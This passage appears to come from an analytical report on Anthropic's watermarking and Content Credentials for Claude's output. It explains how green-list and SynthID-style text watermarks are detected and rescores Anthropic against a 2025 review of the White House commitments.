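The Brennan Center also marked several commitments "not applicable" for Arm, a chip designer. It didn't do this for Anthropic on the technology commitment, which was broader than the White House one because classifiers counted. Arm got full credit for that commitment, partly because it was a founding member of C2PA. This is another reason to doubt Anthropic's default point for working with peers, since even a chip designer could help found a provenance standard.

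### The March 2025 website change

In early March 2025 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that Anthropic had removed the White House commitments from its website. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reports that Anthropic's promises on image-based sexual abuse were still on the site. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the removal "isn't a change in substance", that the company was working on a fix, and that it still followed the commitments.

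The copy of the page that mentions the Economic Index lists the White House commitments and could date from just before the removal or from after the fix. The removal had no practical effect on marking, since Anthropic had no marking system to withdraw, and it came too late to affect the review's scores.

### Voice output and image files

Claude seems to have gained voice output between February and August 2025. Anthropic still described Claude's output as text-only in the copy of the commitments page from February or later, but added "text-to-speech voice output" in the version dated August 28 (Anthropic, 2025).

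The watermarking commitment excludes assistants' default voices. A stock voice reading out Claude's answers fits that exclusion almost exactly, so Anthropic probably had no duty to mark it. Somebody could record the voice and play it to a listener who doesn't recognize it, but the exclusion depends on how a company designs the content, not on what other people do with it later.

Anthropic does not give a date for when Claude began producing image files. In August 2025 the company said it did not provide image outputs. The version of the page updated on July 23, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026) still described Claude's outputs as text-based, but Anthropic had changed a nearby passage on abusive images. The passage had previously said that Claude could not generate such images because it "only produces text output", and it now said only that Claude did not generate images or video "of people".

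Less than three weeks later, Anthropic described how it would label PNG and JPEG files from Claude. These statements are consistent if Claude makes such files without an image generator, either by writing and running code or by processing a picture the user supplies.

### Why Anthropic started marking in 2026

Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026) reports that Anthropic tied its changes to Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act. The provision requires companies whose systems generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable way, so that software can detect it as AI-generated. It took effect on August 2, 2026, with a transition period for systems already on the market.

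A code of practice accompanies the rule. Anthropic said in *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) that it had signed the code in July 2026, as had several other major AI developers, and that there were around 190 signatories. It signed as a provider of both models and systems, a dual role that PPC Land considers significant in *Claude text gains invisible watermarks across 5 Anthropic products*. Companies that build their own products on Claude have to work out separately what Article 50 requires of them.

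The European rule covers text, unlike the White House commitment, and may count as the kind of regulation that ends the White House commitments under their expiry clause. Signatories don't all put the same effort into marking text. OpenAI still focused mainly on marking images and audio, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026).

Anthropic marks Claude's output worldwide because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit the marks to one region. It is still looking at other approaches and could stop marking output for users outside Europe if it finds one that works.

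### What carries a mark

Anthropic's help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes two methods. Claude's text carries a watermark in its choice of words, and files carry Content Credentials.

Every Claude model released since August 2, 2026 has supported marking at launch, and Anthropic has been adding it to older models. The help page now lists 19 models with text watermarks, going back to Claude Opus 3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the flagship model in the 2025 review, is not on the list. On six older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words.

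The watermark is in the model's output itself, so it appears in Anthropic's apps, Claude Code (its programming tool) and the API that other companies build on. It also appears when customers use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services.

Content Credentials are less widespread because they depend on a platform offering Claude's file features. Those platforms include Anthropic's apps and API, and Microsoft's Foundry service. The supported formats are PNG, JPEG and SVG, among others. SVG drawings are written as code, so Anthropic now attaches provenance data to a kind of image that Claude could already make in 2024, when the review treated Claude as producing nothing visual.

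Both kinds of mark identify Claude and not the user, as the White House asked in 2023. Anthropic does not describe any mark for Claude's speech.

### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. It gives each possible next token a probability, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. A watermark uses the choices that readers won't care about. In Anthropic's example, "overcast" and "grey" are both likely to follow "The weather today was cold and", and either would suit the reader.

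The simplest version is the green-list method, one of two that Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, explains:

1. Software combines a secret key with the last few words to sort the possible next words into two groups, favored and unfavored. The groups change at every step, so "grey" may be favored in one sentence and unfavored in the next.
2. The model slightly raises the probability of the favored words and then picks as usual.
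3. A detector with the same key recreates the groups for each position in a text and counts how many of the words were favored.

Suppose the key favors a random half of all words. A person who has never seen the key would use about 100 favored words in a 200-word passage. The standard deviation, which measures how much the count typically varies from the average, is √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.1. If the detector finds 130 favored words, the count is 30 above average, or about 4.2 standard deviations (30/7.1). Unmarked text would contain 130 or more favored words in about one of every 75,000 passages of this length.

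That is strong evidence if someone checks a single passage, but weaker if they check many. Among a million unmarked passages, about 13 would reach 130 by chance.

A watermark is much harder to detect in a short passage. With the same share of favored words, a 20-word passage would have 13, and unmarked text has at least that many about one time in eight, which is too often for any sensible detector to flag it. Anthropic's early warning about short passages still holds.

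The watermark is also weaker where the model has few words to choose from. If half of the 200 words were forced, those 100 would contain about 50 favored words by chance. The other 100, at the same rate as before, would contain 65. The total of 115 is only 2.1 standard deviations above average, which unmarked text reaches about one time in 50. This is why factual passages and computer code are hard to mark. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only correct next word is "Mathematica". Ordinary prose also limits the choice of words. In a 55-word sample paragraph, Every's *Claude’s Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) identifies eight places where a similar word would have worked.

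### Anthropic's own method

In August 2026, Anthropic's help page described a watermark without explaining how it worked. Daring Fireball mocked the omission on August 11 with the headline "Anthropic Posts 'How Claude Marks AI-Generated Content' Without Explaining How Claude Marks AI ...". Three days later, Anthropic disclosed that it uses a version of SynthID-Text, a method that Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024. Google has used SynthID on text from its Gemini models since that year. Anthropic traced this family of methods to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

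SynthID-Text favors words differently from the green-list method. The model draws several candidate words using its normal probabilities, then picks one through a kind of knockout tournament, using scores calculated from the key and the preceding words. Over many sentences, "overcast" and "grey" should come up about as often as they would without the watermark. But the winning words tend to have high scores, so a detector can add up the scores much as a green-list detector counts favored words.

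Most of the evidence that watermarking doesn't make the writing worse comes from Google. Google DeepMind gave some Gemini users watermarked answers and found no statistically significant difference in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a separate controlled study, people who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality. Anthropic said its internal tests on Claude also found no effect, but it gave no figures.

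Anthropic has not published its exact settings, as Every points out. Its post and help page also don't give a false-alarm rate or a minimum length for reliable detection. The figure of 130 out of 200 therefore illustrates how detection works in general, and Claude's real numbers could be better or worse.

### Who can check for the marks

Anyone can use Anthropic's free web tool, *Check if a file was made with Claude*, to look for a Content Credential from Claude in a file. The tool runs in the browser, so the file stays on the user's device. Other software that reads C2PA data can also find the credential.

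Anthropic's text detector, by contrast, is in private preview. It is open to groups such as regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and schools, and to some businesses that are legally required to check their own output. Others can register their interest. As of November 20, 2026, most people still couldn't test for the watermark, according to Stellman. Caution is reasonable because anyone with unlimited access to a detector could keep editing a text until the watermark disappeared. But a watermark does little to inform the public if almost nobody can check for it.

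Neither a positive nor a negative result proves who wrote a text. Axios warned that text might be detected as Claude's even if Claude had only proofread, formatted or translated it. Anthropic considers this unlikely for light proofreading, because Claude chooses too few of the words. Translation is a bigger problem because Claude chooses every word. A student who writes an essay in Polish and has Claude translate it into English would hand in a fully watermarked essay.

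Light editing probably leaves some of the watermark in place, but a complete rewrite removes it. Mixing Claude's text into other writing can also hide the watermark. Claude's files can lose their Content Credentials as easily as any other files. A negative result doesn't show whether another company's model was used, because other companies use different keys or methods.

### The four indicators on 2026 evidence

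The 2025 review covers evidence only through the end of 2024, so the table below applies the review's criteria unofficially and is not a score from Wang and colleagues.

| Indicator | Evidence in 2026 | Point on evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | Claude has voice output, but Anthropic describes no mark for it | Unclear |
| Visual content | Content Credentials on PNG, JPEG and SVG files | Yes |
| Detection tools | Free file checker, plus a text detector for selected organizations | Yes |
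| Work with peers | Anthropic signed the EU code and uses the C2PA format | Unclear |

Anthropic seems likely to earn the point for visual content, because Wang and colleagues gave Stability AI the same point for building Content Credentials into its API. The file checker alone should earn the detection point, since Amazon received it for a tool that recognizes only Amazon's own watermark.

The text watermark is probably the most ambitious part of the system, but it would add almost nothing to Anthropic's score, because the audio and visual indicators don't apply to text and the file checker already covers detection.

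The reviewers could accept the White House's exclusion for default voices and give Anthropic another point by default for audio. But their criterion covers audio from "any" of a company's public models and doesn't repeat the exclusion. A reviewer who applied the criterion literally would give a 0 without evidence of a mark.

For work with peers, the review credited companies that helped develop standards, such as Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA. Anthropic has adopted a standard that others wrote. Its July 2026 page lists work with the US standards agency NIST and several industry groups, but doesn't connect any of it to marking AI content. The page also mentions working "across industry and academia" on watermarking, without naming anyone. A generous reviewer might accept this together with Anthropic's signature on the EU code, but a strict one would ask what Anthropic had contributed. If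 the strict reviewer gave a 0 for both work with peers and audio, Anthropic's score on the watermarking commitment would fall from 100% to 50%, even though it now marks most of what Claude produces.
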